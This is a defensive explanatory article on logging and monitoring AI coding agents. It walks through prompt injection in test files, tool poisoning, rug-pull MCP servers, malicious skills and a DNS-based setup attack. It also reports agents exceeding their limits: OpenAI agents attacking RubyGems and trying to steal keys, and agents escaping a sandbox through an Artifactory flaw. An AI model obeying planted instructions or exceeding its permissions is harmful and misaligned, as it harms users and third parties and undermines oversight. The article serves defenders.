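# Monitoring and Logging AI Agent Actions to Detect Security Incidents

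## What agents do on a computer, and what it means to log it

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can take actions on a computer as well as write text. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files, run commands and test software for developers. Other agents handle email, calendars or spreadsheets. Some of these actions bring in software or text from outside the organisation, and either can be hostile. To detect such an attack, or to work out afterwards what happened, a security team needs a record of what the agent did and what the computer did as a result.

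### The agent loop

A language model only takes in text and returns text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, an ordinary program that passes text to the model, carries out its requests and enforces permissions. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of coding models, uses the word "agent" only for the model together with its harness. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

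The OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin has described that loop for Codex. In outline it goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read. In Codex this includes standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note of the current folder and the user's request.
2. The model reads the context and returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this shell command in this folder".
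3. The harness decides whether to allow the call, and if so executes it.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and sends the longer text back to the model.

The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) says a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before that point. A session is one continuous run of this kind, for a user or a scheduled job, and has its own identifier. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes broadly the same loop in Claude Code, Codex and the general-purpose agent OpenClaw.

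Step 3 varies a good deal. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists permission checks, policy rules, validation of the request's details and human approval as controls a harness may apply. Harnesses commonly use an allowlist, running listed commands at once and asking the user about anything else. Many also have a mode that skips some or all of these questions. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this mode by giving six coding harnesses two tasks with malicious instructions planted in the working materials. The share of the attacker's intended effects that came about was 29.2% when a second model reviewed the permission requests and 95.6% with automatic approval. Automatic approval is still appealing because the share of checks on the legitimate work that passed also rose, from 77.1% to 95.4%.

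The context collects every request and every result, but it is a poor log of the session. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, partly in encrypted form. Pirch and colleagues note that in agents like OpenClaw, the user may see only some of the transcript, depending on the channel and the settings. The context also contains only what the tools returned, which can leave out much of what they did.

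### Packages, install scripts and MCP servers

Programmers build most software partly out of packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that other people maintain. An online shop might use a package that formats prices, and that package is then a direct dependency of the shop's software. If the price formatter itself relies on a package that rounds numbers, the rounding package is an indirect dependency: it arrives along with the formatter, although nobody at the shop chose it. Both come from a package registry, a service from which anyone can download packages by name. For JavaScript the main registry is npm, and a developer who types "npm install" followed by a name gets the package of that name from it. (The program that does the installing is also called npm.)

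Packages change often, so a project keeps a lockfile, a list of the exact package versions it installed. With a lockfile, two developers who set up the shop's software a month apart get the same version of the rounding package. According to npm's manual page *package-lock.json*, each entry gives the package's version, the address it came from and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the contents change. The entry also flags whether the package has an install script. The lockfile is therefore useful evidence of which packages were installed, but it doesn't record what their install scripts did.

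An install script is code in a package that runs automatically when someone installs the package. A package for resizing images might use one to compile part of itself for the user's machine. The npm manual lists three such scripts, "preinstall", "install" and "postinstall", which run in that order. Install scripts also let attackers run code as soon as a package is installed, without waiting for someone to use it. GitHub, which owns npm, reports that attackers use them to steal credentials, the passwords and access keys that give a program access to other services. An attack that reaches its victim through software or a service the victim trusts and uses is called a supply-chain attack.

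Until recently, npm ran these scripts without requiring approval. Version 12 stopped doing so for a project's dependencies, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July. Developers now have to approve the packages whose scripts they want to run, and GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the approvals go into the project's settings file, which the whole team shares. The change prevents many silent installations, but it has no effect on projects that still use an older version of npm or on packages that someone has approved.

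Agents can also reach external tools and data through an open protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each tool or data source sits behind an MCP server, a program that offers its functions to the agent. In Bolin's example, a weather server adds a forecast tool to Codex's list, and the model can then request a forecast by latitude and longitude the same way it requests a shell command. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. The sandbox does not cover MCP tools, so their makers have to add any limits themselves.

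### The left-date session

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent runs "npm install left-date". The package's install script reads a credentials file and connects to the external address 203.0.113.9. The agent then reports success.

The script runs only if the project uses a version of npm older than 12 or someone has approved left-date's scripts. Beyond that, the attack took only one tool call by the model and one command executed by the harness. The script, in a process that npm started, opened the credentials file and the connection, neither of which the model or the harness had requested. Only the text npm printed came back to the context, and a script can do its work without printing anything. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that an agent may be unable to observe all the logs from code it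 has executed, and list this among the conditions that can lead to incidents.

So the report of success may agree with everything in the context and still not help the developer. When Zhu and colleagues designed their tests, they found that a model's statement that it has finished or refused can contradict the actual state of the machine. They therefore judged each run by changes to files and databases, recorded events, and what the receiving end of a connection had received. An investigator of the left-date session would have to do the same. A script read the credentials and then connected to an outside address, but the investigator would need to check the records to find out whether it sent them there.

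### Events, traces and the people who read them

The basic unit of record-keeping is the event, a time-stamped record of one thing that happened. The script opening the credentials file would be one event, and its connecting to 203.0.113.9 would be another. A span records an operation that takes time. It includes the operation's start, its end and its parent, which is the larger operation it belongs to. The span for the npm command would run from when the harness launched it to when it finished, and its parent might be the span for the developer's whole request. All the spans of one task form a tree called a trace. An investigator can use the trace to follow a command back to the request that led to it, without having to guess from the timestamps.

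Telemetry means the events, traces and measurements, such as tool calls per minute, that a running system sends out about itself. Larger organisations send much of it to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from many sources, searches them and raises alerts. If the SIEM receives both the harness's records and the network's, an analyst can see the npm command alongside the connection that followed it. With only one set of records, the analyst sees either an unremarkable installation or a connection with no known cause.

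A log of an agent's tool calls can miss actions that those calls set off. Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system: the model is like an untrusted user, tools are like the calls programs use to ask the system for something, and the harness is like the kernel, the core of the system that grants or refuses those calls. On this comparison, the harness is the natural place to keep a log, since every tool call passes through it. But the left-date script got its file and its connection from the computer's real kernel, without going through the harness. A log of tool calls would therefore include the installation but not the file access or the connection.

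Monitoring, logging and forensic analysis all involve these records, and people often confuse them. Monitoring means watching events as they happen, in time to respond. For example, an alert on the connection to 203.0.113.9 might let someone cut it off. Logging means keeping a record, whether or not anyone is looking at it. Forensic analysis means working backwards from the record after the fact. An analyst might start with the connection, then find the process that opened it, the npm command that started the process, and finally the tool call. This could identify left-date as the entry point, where hostile code first came in. Ezell and colleagues similarly treat an agent incident as the end of a chain of causes. They propose that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, so that investigators can test their explanations against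 these records.

Forensic analysis can use only what someone chose to log beforehand. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten kinds of security mechanism in 40 coding harnesses, using material collected up to the end of August 2026. They confirmed audit logging, a record of security-relevant actions and decisions for later review, in 22 harnesses, 20 of which had it on by default. For nearly all the others, the available evidence was inconclusive. Audit logging was also the only one of the ten mechanisms they did not test in practice, so the survey does not show how much an investigator could learn from the logs.

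### Why ordinary monitoring fits agents badly

Security teams already record what people and programs do on company machines, and much of that practice applies to agents. The first difficulty is identifying who acted. The harness has the user's privileges, while the model chooses which files and commands those privileges act on. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, call this a confused-deputy problem, the standard term for an outsider getting a trusted program to misuse its authority. If the agent runs under the developer's own account, the machine's logs may show the npm command under the developer's name, as if the developer had typed it. An unrestricted shell command can also read secrets, install packages and reach the network.

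Agents also behave irregularly because they choose their steps at run time. Pirch and colleagues point out that even a written skill, a set of instructions for a particular kind of task, can produce different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. A nightly backup job does much the same thing every night, so a change in its behaviour stands out, but a command that an agent has never run before is only weak evidence that something is wrong.

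The 2,500 test runs by Zhu and colleagues produced 81,155 tool calls in 589 hours of running time, an average of about 32 calls in a 14-minute run, or one every 26 seconds. A person could follow one agent at that speed with some effort, but nobody could follow fifty. The number of tool calls also understates the activity, because one call can start a program that performs thousands of operations.

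The least familiar difficulty is that text an agent reads can change what it does. Bouras and colleagues describe a tampered test file that prints an official-looking note among the test results. The note says that a signing key has changed and that the agent should put the new key into a certain source file to restore the build. The new key belongs to the attacker. This is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model will read. A virus scanner would miss the note because it contains no malicious program, and a rule against dangerous commands would miss the edit because editing source files is a coding agent's normal work. A log of the agent's actions would show an ordinary edit. To find out why the agent made it, an investigator would also need the text that the model had read just before.

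## How installing a package can let an attacker in

In the left-date session, the incident began when the agent ran "npm install left-date". An investigator can't tell from that command alone how the package came to be malicious or why the agent chose it. The package may have been legitimate until someone stole its maintainer's password, or the model may have made up a name that an attacker had already registered. The investigator needs to know which happened, because the evidence and the other possible victims differ in each case.

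### Trusted packages that attackers take over

An attacker who gains control of a popular package can reach everyone who installs its next version. On 8 September 2025, attackers took control of several npm packages, including chalk and debug, after tricking a maintainer by posing as npm's support staff. Oligo Security, which sells software for monitoring programs as they run, then found the malicious version of debug in customers' systems that used OpenAI's Codex. It had arrived as an indirect dependency. Codex used a search tool called ripgrep, which used a package called https-proxy-agent. That package required any version of debug beginning with 4, and the registry supplied the attackers' version.

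The Codex users seem to have suffered little harm. The injected code watched for cryptocurrency payments in web browsers, confirmed losses across all victims came to about $1,000, and Oligo reports no theft from the affected customers. The dependency was part of Codex itself, so the model did not choose it. Oligo argues that agents amplify the risk because they install and run dependencies without human review. That is fair with respect to speed, but a person installing the same software by hand that day would probably have received the same version, and few people inspect the dependencies of their dependencies.

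A March 2026 campaign by a criminal group called TeamPCP was more dangerous because it targeted credentials. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to 19 March, when the group compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. The group then compromised npm packages and a second security scanner, Checkmarx KICS. On 24 March it published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. It did the same with the telnyx package three days later.

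The attackers used the credentials from each theft to carry out the next. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, LiteLLM's automated build process ran the compromised Trivy, which gave the attackers the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The malicious versions then collected more credentials from whoever installed them. Trend Micro found that these versions could also spread through clusters of servers and install a backdoor, a hidden way for the attackers to return. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM about three hours after the first malicious upload. Snyk puts LiteLLM's downloads at roughly 3.4 million a day, which averages to about 425,000 in three hours, though many of those would have been of older versions.

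A human would have noticed little wrong, because the package was well known, its name was correct and the publishing credentials were genuine. A cautious developer might have waited a few days before installing a new version, but an agent told to update a project has no particular reason to wait.

The remaining evidence is mostly versions and times. A project's list of direct dependencies may give only a range of versions, such as "4" for the debug package, so Oligo recommends recording what programs actually load. If a lockfile exists, it and the installation time can together show that a machine was exposed.

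### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the made-up package names in its answers and register malicious packages under those names. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, an older trick in which the attacker registers a likely misspelling of a real package's name.

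At the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues presented the best-known measurements of how often models invent package names. They collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. Overall, 19.7% of the packages the models named did not exist (Churchill, 2026, *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*). The rate was much lower for commercial models (5.2%) than for open-source models (21.7%). In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

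In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, then checked the doubtful package names against the live registries in November 2026. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named. The best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, did about as well as the best model of 2024, so commercial models had barely improved by this measure. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model tested, had caught up with the commercial models at 4.8%.

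Small open models, which some developers run on their own machines, still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they named. One small Qwen model invented nearly half of the packages it named across all its answers. Retrieval, which adds looked-up information to the prompt, lowered the Python average to 11.5%.

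An invented package name does no harm until someone registers it, and Churilov found that people registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months. Churilov had accidentally left a list of names public for that period, but those names were no more likely to be registered than the ones that had stayed private. However, all five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several AI companies. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed, and someone registered another with malware after the tests. Churilov estimates that a search on this scale would cost an attacker only about $1,160.

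Churilov's rates come from single answers to programming questions, whereas an agent that tries to install an unregistered name sees the command fail and can choose another. Once an attacker has registered the name, the same command succeeds without a warning. Failed installations are worth logging because they show a security team which invented names its agents try to use. Checking that a package exists isn't enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small local models were already on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes.

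The same problem affects code repositories, the online folders in which developers share whole projects. Tom's Hardware's *HalluSquatting is the latest agentic AI exploit* describes research at Tel Aviv University, the Technion and Intuit in which agents invented repository names up to 85% of the time. This worst-case figure is a poor guide to how often agents invent names in ordinary use.

A human can do better by inspecting the package before installing it. Churchill describes an engineer at the software firm Softjourn whose coding agent recommended a package with an invented name that an attacker had registered. The firm requires a manual check of any package an AI recommends. The engineer opened the source code, saw that the repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and stopped. An agent could look up the same facts, but with automatic approval nothing would require it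 to.

After such an installation, the lockfile would list the package like any other, but the session's transcript can show where the name came from. If the name first appears in the model's output, rather than in the user's request or anything the model had read, the model probably made it up.

### Documentation written to persuade agents

Attackers can also publish a package that does something useful and describe it so that a model is likely to choose it. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) reports one such campaign, which the security company ReversingLabs named PromptMink. Its "bait" packages offered functions for cryptocurrency software and contained no malicious code themselves. Each had many dependencies, most of them popular and harmless, but a few were "payload" packages that contained the malware.

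This arrangement made the campaign hard to stop. When npm removed one payload package in October 2025, the attackers published a replacement with identical code on the same day and updated a bait package to use it. The bait package stayed in place and kept its reputation. Over seven months, ReversingLabs found more than 300 versions of 60 packages, and it attributes them to a North Korean group known as Famous Chollima.

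In February 2026, a commit (a recorded code change) added a bait package as a dependency of a cryptocurrency trading project. The commit listed Claude Opus as a co-author. The payload could search for credential files and send them to the attackers, which gave the attackers access to users' wallets. Later versions copied whole projects and added the attackers' key for remote login.

Pezo suspects that agents were the real targets, partly because every package came with a README file praising how well the package did its job. Attackers can also test such a text on a model before they publish it, which they can't easily do with a human victim. Pezo's suspicion is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Pezo writes that the packages deceived agents more successfully than people, but gives no count of human victims for comparison. The two examples given are the trading project and a bot that mentioned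 on Moltbook, a forum for agents, that it had used one of the bait packages.

A developer might have asked who else used the bait package or who had published it. But someone who read the package's own code would have found nothing wrong, and would have had to check its dependencies one by one to find the malware. Even that would have been difficult in the later versions, because the attackers had moved the malware into compiled files, which neither people nor models can easily read.

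The co-author line is unusually good evidence because it ties a model to a particular change on a particular date, but it is only text, and a harness may not add it. The README from that time is harder to recover because the attackers could have rewritten it since, so the session's transcript may contain the only remaining copy.

### Setup errors that lead an agent to run hostile code

In the cases so far, the harmful code was somewhere in a package. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, showed that an attacker can keep it out of the downloaded files altogether. They work at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems, and their demonstration used Claude Code and a made-up project with ordinary setup notes. It went like this:

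1. A developer asks Claude Code to get the project running, and the agent installs the packages that the notes list.
2. The agent tries to start the program, which stops with an error message. The message explains that the program needs initialising and gives the command for it.
3. The agent runs that command, which starts a setup script.
4. The script looks up a "configuration value" in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, and executes whatever comes back.
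5. The value is a command that connects the machine to the attacker, who can now do anything the developer's account can do.

The terminal shows only that the platform is initialising and that the environment is ready. The attacker can change the command at any time by editing the DNS entry, without modifying the project.

Many developers would also have run the suggested command, because error messages often include the fix, though a careful one might have opened the setup script first. Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that every file in the project would pass review seems too strong. The files don't contain the final command, but they do contain the line that executes an unknown value from the internet, and a good reviewer should object to that line. Hall and Engelbrecht also report only one working demonstration and no success rate, so it is unclear how often the attack would work on Claude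 Code or another agent.

They are also too pessimistic about the network evidence, saying that monitoring would show only a name lookup. The command does arrive through a lookup, but the attacker's connection is a network event too, and the computer can record which process opened it. A log of tool calls would add the error message and the setup command that followed. The hostile command itself is the easiest evidence to lose, because many DNS logs record the query but not the response, and the attacker may have replaced the entry with something harmless by the time anyone investigates.

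### Malware that uses or alters the agent on the machine

Malware that arrives by another route can also use a coding agent. Nx, a tool for building large software projects, is downloaded millions of times a week. In August 2025, attackers used a flaw in the project's automated workflow to steal its publishing credentials, then released eight malicious versions. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) describes what their install script did. It looked for three coding agents, Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, and started any it found with permission questions switched off. It prompted the agent to list files that might hold keys or cryptocurrency wallets. The script then read those files and uploaded them to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. According to Snyk's timeline, npm removed the malicious versions about four hours after the first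 one appeared.

The attack worked the same way whether a person or an agent had installed Nx. The attackers used an agent to search the disk, although the script could have done this itself, as most malware of this type does. The developer trusted the agent, and it routinely read files, so the search was less likely to stand out.

The attack also left other obvious signs. It left its list of files in a temporary folder and added a shutdown command to the files that run when a terminal opens. Snyk also advises victims to search their shell history for the options that skip permissions. That check could easily miss the attack, because shell history records the commands that someone types, and here the install script started the agents directly. A record of each process and its parent would be more reliable, because it would show an npm installation starting a coding agent, which it has few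 good reasons to do.

Other malware has changed agents' settings to survive the package's removal. *I handed Claude Code the keys*, a developer's account, describes a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that changed two files in a project folder. One change made the code editor run the malware whenever somebody opened the folder, and the other made Claude Code run it at the start of each session. If a developer committed these files to the shared project, colleagues could receive them without installing anything, but the project's version history would record the change. Security teams can also monitor such files directly, since the files change far less often than the code around them.

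In February 2026, an attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline, another coding agent, on npm. Its install script installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on the developer's machine. OpenClaw is legitimate software, so a scanner that looks for known malware would have been unlikely to flag it. The parent process would have been more useful evidence, because it would have shown that a Cline update had installed OpenClaw.

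### When agents publish the packages

Agents can also upload packages, which puts other people at risk. On 11 and 12 May 2026, RubyGems, the main registry for the Ruby language, received more than 2,000 packages. It stopped accepting new users for four days. The campaign baffled security companies because the packages collected publicly available information from British local government websites.

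Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the uploads to agents running inside OpenAI. The agents exploited RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages. Code in their packages ran on the site's servers during the build and fetched web pages. The agents also tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys through a previously unreported flaw. Kitts and colleagues don't know whether the agents succeeded.

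Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen gave it as their author. This alone is weak evidence of a link to OpenAI, because anyone could have used that label. The agents' working methods are stronger evidence. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 1,397 packages mentioned a web-reading service that OpenAI's agents had also used heavily in an earlier incident on a German wiki, and that 49 of the files accessed were the same in both incidents. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) considers this overlap the most convincing point, because OpenAI had confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

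OpenAI's reply largely settles who was responsible. Muncaster quotes the company as saying that its agents used RubyGems to reach the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". That fits what the packages collected. But "benign" describes the purpose of the tasks, and the methods included running code on another organisation's servers. The quoted statement doesn't mention the attempt to steal keys.

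Kitts and colleagues worked from the public packages and conversations with the people who run RubyGems and RubyDoc.info. They had no access to the models' reasoning or OpenAI's internal records, so they couldn't explain why the agents chose this method. They understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the registry it was responsible. Willison infers that OpenAI either couldn't find the incident in its own logs or found it and kept quiet. An organisation that logs only what its agents download would miss an incident like this. A single upload can also spread harm quickly. According to StepSecurity, a package published by an Anthropic agent ran on 15 systems within about an hour.

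### How far prevention reduces the need for detection

Four common controls would have stopped many of these attacks, though none of them would have stopped them all.

| Control | Would probably have stopped | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact versions from a lockfile | LiteLLM, in projects already on a safe version | Any package an agent adds for the first time |
| A seven-day delay before using new releases | LiteLLM; Nx in August 2025 | PromptMink's older bait packages; the 0DIN demonstration |
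| Disabled install scripts | Nx in August 2025 | PromptMink; the 0DIN demonstration |
| A list of approved packages | Invented names; PromptMink | LiteLLM and Nx, if already approved |

Delaying the installation of new releases seems to give the most protection for the effort against stolen publishing credentials, because the registries removed the malicious LiteLLM and Nx releases within hours. The delay only helps if somebody else finds the malware during the wait, and it holds back urgent security fixes unless the team makes exceptions. It is less effective against a patient attacker, who can register an invented package name and leave the package alone for a month.

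Pinning, which means fixing a dependency to an exact version, suits established projects best. Oligo found that only a small minority of projects had pinned the debug package to a safe version. Agents also weaken this protection during normal work, because adding or updating a package writes a new entry in the lockfile. Some software bypasses the lockfile. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a December 2023 attack on Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, which reached applications because a small loader fetched the latest version of a library each time it ran.

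*Package Security Defenses for AI Agents* (Nesbitt, 2026) recommends disabling install scripts by default and suggests that agents tolerate the extra inconvenience better than people do. Disabling them removes the easiest way in, but hostile code can also run later, when a program loads the package, as it did with debug and with PromptMink's payloads. In the left-date session, if npm had refused to run the install script, the agent would next have run the failing test to check its fix. If the attacker had put the same code in the body of left-date, the test could have loaded it, and the theft would have happened a few seconds later.

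A list of approved packages is the strictest of the four. It would have blocked most invented names, but someone has to review each request, and much of an agent's usefulness comes from not having to ask. A private registry placed between the agents and the public registries can apply the list automatically, but the registry is also one more program to defend. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the company's package proxy, to escape their sandbox.

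Another check is whether a package has provenance, a signed record of where it came from. The malicious Nx versions lacked the provenance that recent genuine versions had, so an automatic check could have flagged them. But this check also depends on the security of the publishing system. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports a weakness in the npm feature that lets a project's build system publish releases without a stored password. The affected packages had 10 million downloads.

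Prevention is still worth the effort, if only because it leaves fewer incidents to investigate. Most of the remaining incidents occur when an approved package becomes malicious, code runs after installation, or a control fails silently. Nesbitt describes a silent failure at Nx in May 2026. The project had configured a seven-day delay on new releases, but its version of the package manager pnpm was too old to support the setting. pnpm skipped the check, and a contributor installed a malicious dependency that was 77 minutes old. Anyone who read the project's settings would have thought the delay was working. A log comparing each package's publication and installation times would have exposed the failure immediately, a week before the stolen credentials helped the attackers publish a malicious version of Nx's editor extension.

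## How outside tools, servers and skills add risk

Hostile material can also reach an agent through an MCP server or a skill's written instructions. Like a package, either can contain ordinary malware, but both also add text to the model's context, where an attacker can plant a prompt injection.

### What happens when an agent connects to a server

An MCP server can run locally, as a process that the harness starts on the user's machine, or remotely, on somebody else's computer. The exchange is much the same either way. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tools, uses a weather service as its example:

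1. The harness asks the server for a list of its tools. For each one the server returns a name ("get_weather"), a description in ordinary language and a schema, which sets out the arguments the tool accepts (here, a location).
2. The harness adds the list to the model's context. The user is now trusting text that the server's author wrote.
3. The model chooses a tool and fills in the arguments. The harness sends them to the server, often with a credential, so the user is trusting the server's operator with both.
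4. The server runs its code, and the user is trusting that the code does only what the description says.
5. The server returns a result, which the harness adds to the context. The user is now also trusting whoever wrote the material in the result, who may have nothing to do with the server.

The model cannot check step 4 because it reads only the tool's description, not its code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers with their descriptions, and found that 9.93% did not match. Most of the mismatched descriptions misstated the tool's main function, often by overstating what the code did, which looks more like carelessness than malice. But the researchers also looked for tools that send data to an outside address when the description doesn't mention it.

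The specification recommends that harnesses ask the user before sensitive operations, show the arguments first and log tool use. None of this is compulsory.

### Hostile instructions in a tool's description

An attacker who controls a tool's description can use it to give the model instructions, which security researchers call tool poisoning. Microsoft (2026) illustrates this with a finance team's agent that uses an outside server to check suppliers' bank details. The tool's description contains a hidden instruction to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to each request, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects the invoices, sends the summary along with the bank details, and gives the analyst a normal-looking answer.

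The agent had permission for each step. It read the invoices with the analyst's access rights and sent them to a server the team had approved, so a log of tool names alone would look normal. A log that included the arguments would show invoices going to a service that needed only bank details, and the reason would be in the tool's description.

Reading a tool's description before approving the tool may not reveal an attack. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes how invisible characters can hide instructions from the person approving a tool while the model still receives them. The log should therefore keep the description's raw text, since a screenshot of the approval window could miss the hidden instructions. According to the same paper, an outside server can also offer a tool with the same name as one of the harness's own,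 such as "read_file", and so receive calls meant for the original. The log should record which server supplied each tool, because the tool's name alone may not identify it.

Overt poisoning seems to be rare so far. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the source code of 14,353 servers in the official MCP registry and found no cases. The scanner looked for known patterns, so it could have missed disguised instructions.

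### Tools that change after approval

In Microsoft's example, the team had approved the server while its description was harmless. A later update added the hostile text but left the tool's name and its summary for users unchanged. Security researchers call this a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, also uses the term for servers whose code, dependencies or network address change after approval. The catalogue reports that current harnesses do not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

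*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a real case that came to light in August 2026, in which a server called productivity-suite offered to format and summarise text. After three tool calls from the same client, the server began to return different descriptions, which instructed the agent to look for login keys and cloud credentials and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who tried the tools once or twice would have seen only the harmless version.

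The attacker tried to spread the Deadbugz server by proposing 23 changes to other people's GitHub projects in 74 minutes. No project had merged any of them when Fogel checked, so the case is better evidence of the technique than of harm. Model Context Protocol rules released two weeks earlier forbid a server to change its list of tools as a side effect of other requests. The Deadbugz server did roughly that, and a harness would have noticed only if it compared the tool descriptions itself.

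Legitimate servers also change often. Kraishan examined the version histories of 8,900 servers and found that 40.6% had at least one silent change, meaning a new description or destination under the same identifiers. In 370 cases, a remote server had moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the harness can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't store tool descriptions, so nobody knows how often the text that models read changes.

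### Servers that do their job and copy the data

The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. Its developer had taken Postmark's own code and published it on npm under the same name. The first 15 versions worked as expected, but in September 2025 the security company Koi reported that version 1.0.16 had added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every message to an address belonging to the developer. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, also traces the start of the malicious behaviour to version 1.0.16.

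Koi's estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day is a guess. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth were in active use, each by an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total and says the developer uploaded the package on 15 September. OSV published its entry on 26 September. If those dates are right, the package had been available for less than two weeks by then, which casts doubt on Koi's description of it as an established tool.

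The harness's log would have been almost no help to a victim. The model supplied the recipient, subject and text, and the server added the blind copy afterwards, so the arguments and results looked normal. The server could do this without any change to the tool's description. The useful evidence would have been the package's version number and the email service's own records, which Koi advised victims to search for the developer's domain.

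A digital signature would not have prevented this. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that a signature on an MCP server verifies who published it but not what the code does with data. The paper also notes that a harness usually starts a local server once and keeps it running for the whole session. A malicious server can therefore collect the inputs of every call it handles in that session.

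### Hostile content from an honest tool

A server that works as intended can also deliver an attack. HOL's *MCP Tool Poisoning* describes a 2025 demonstration by AIM Security in which a crafted message on Slack, a workplace chat service, reached an agent through an approved Slack server. The message contained a prompt injection, like the note in the tampered test file described earlier. Without any access to the server, an attacker can do this by getting a message into a channel that the agent will read.

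In this case, the server's identity, version, code and descriptions would all pass inspection. The evidence is in the result of one tool call, and the harness's copy of that result may be the only one left, as with PromptMink's README files. The specification advises harnesses to validate results before passing them to the model, but checking a result's format is much easier than recognising an instruction in ordinary prose.

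### Skills from public marketplaces

A skill is usually a folder that contains instructions for a task, in a file called SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts for the agent to run. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use malicious scripts from attacks that use malicious instructions in the text. Users download skills from online marketplaces such as ClawHub, which serves the OpenClaw agent. In early 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish skills on ClawHub.

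*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes a ClawHub skill that was advertised as fetching data from Yahoo Finance but had no financial functions. Its instructions said that the user first had to install another program, and linked to a download that the attacker controlled. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% relied on a fake prerequisite of this kind.

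Researchers named the main campaign ClawHavoc. The programs it installed stole browser passwords, login keys, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that customers use to pay for language models. The reported size depends on who counted and when:

- *ASTELD* (2026) cites an initial audit by Koi, which found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%.
- It also cites a wider scan by Bitdefender, which found at least 824 among more than 10,700, or about 8%.
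- *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) gives a total of at least 1,184 by 5 February, from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

These figures count uploads and don't show how many users installed a malicious skill. A few people made most of the uploads, and two accounts published 81% of the skills in the *MalSkillBench* collection. The figures are also a poor guide to ClawHub's later state, because it hosted more than 56,000 skills by July, according to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026).

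*ASTELD* argues that code scanners are fundamentally insufficient against malicious skills, because an attack can consist entirely of written instructions. Some do, but *MalSkillBench* found that most real attacks were conventional malware delivered in a new way. Logs of downloads and new processes should therefore reveal many of these attacks. They would be less useful against skills such as moltbookagent, which used a helper script to rewrite the agent's own prompt.

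Timing is also less useful for detecting malicious skills than malicious packages. Reading a credentials file looks out of place during a package installation, but a malicious skill runs while the agent is working on a task, and its instructions can describe the same action as part of setting up a login. To tell whether the login setup was genuine, an investigator needs the skill's text as it was when the agent loaded it.

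### How common flawed servers are

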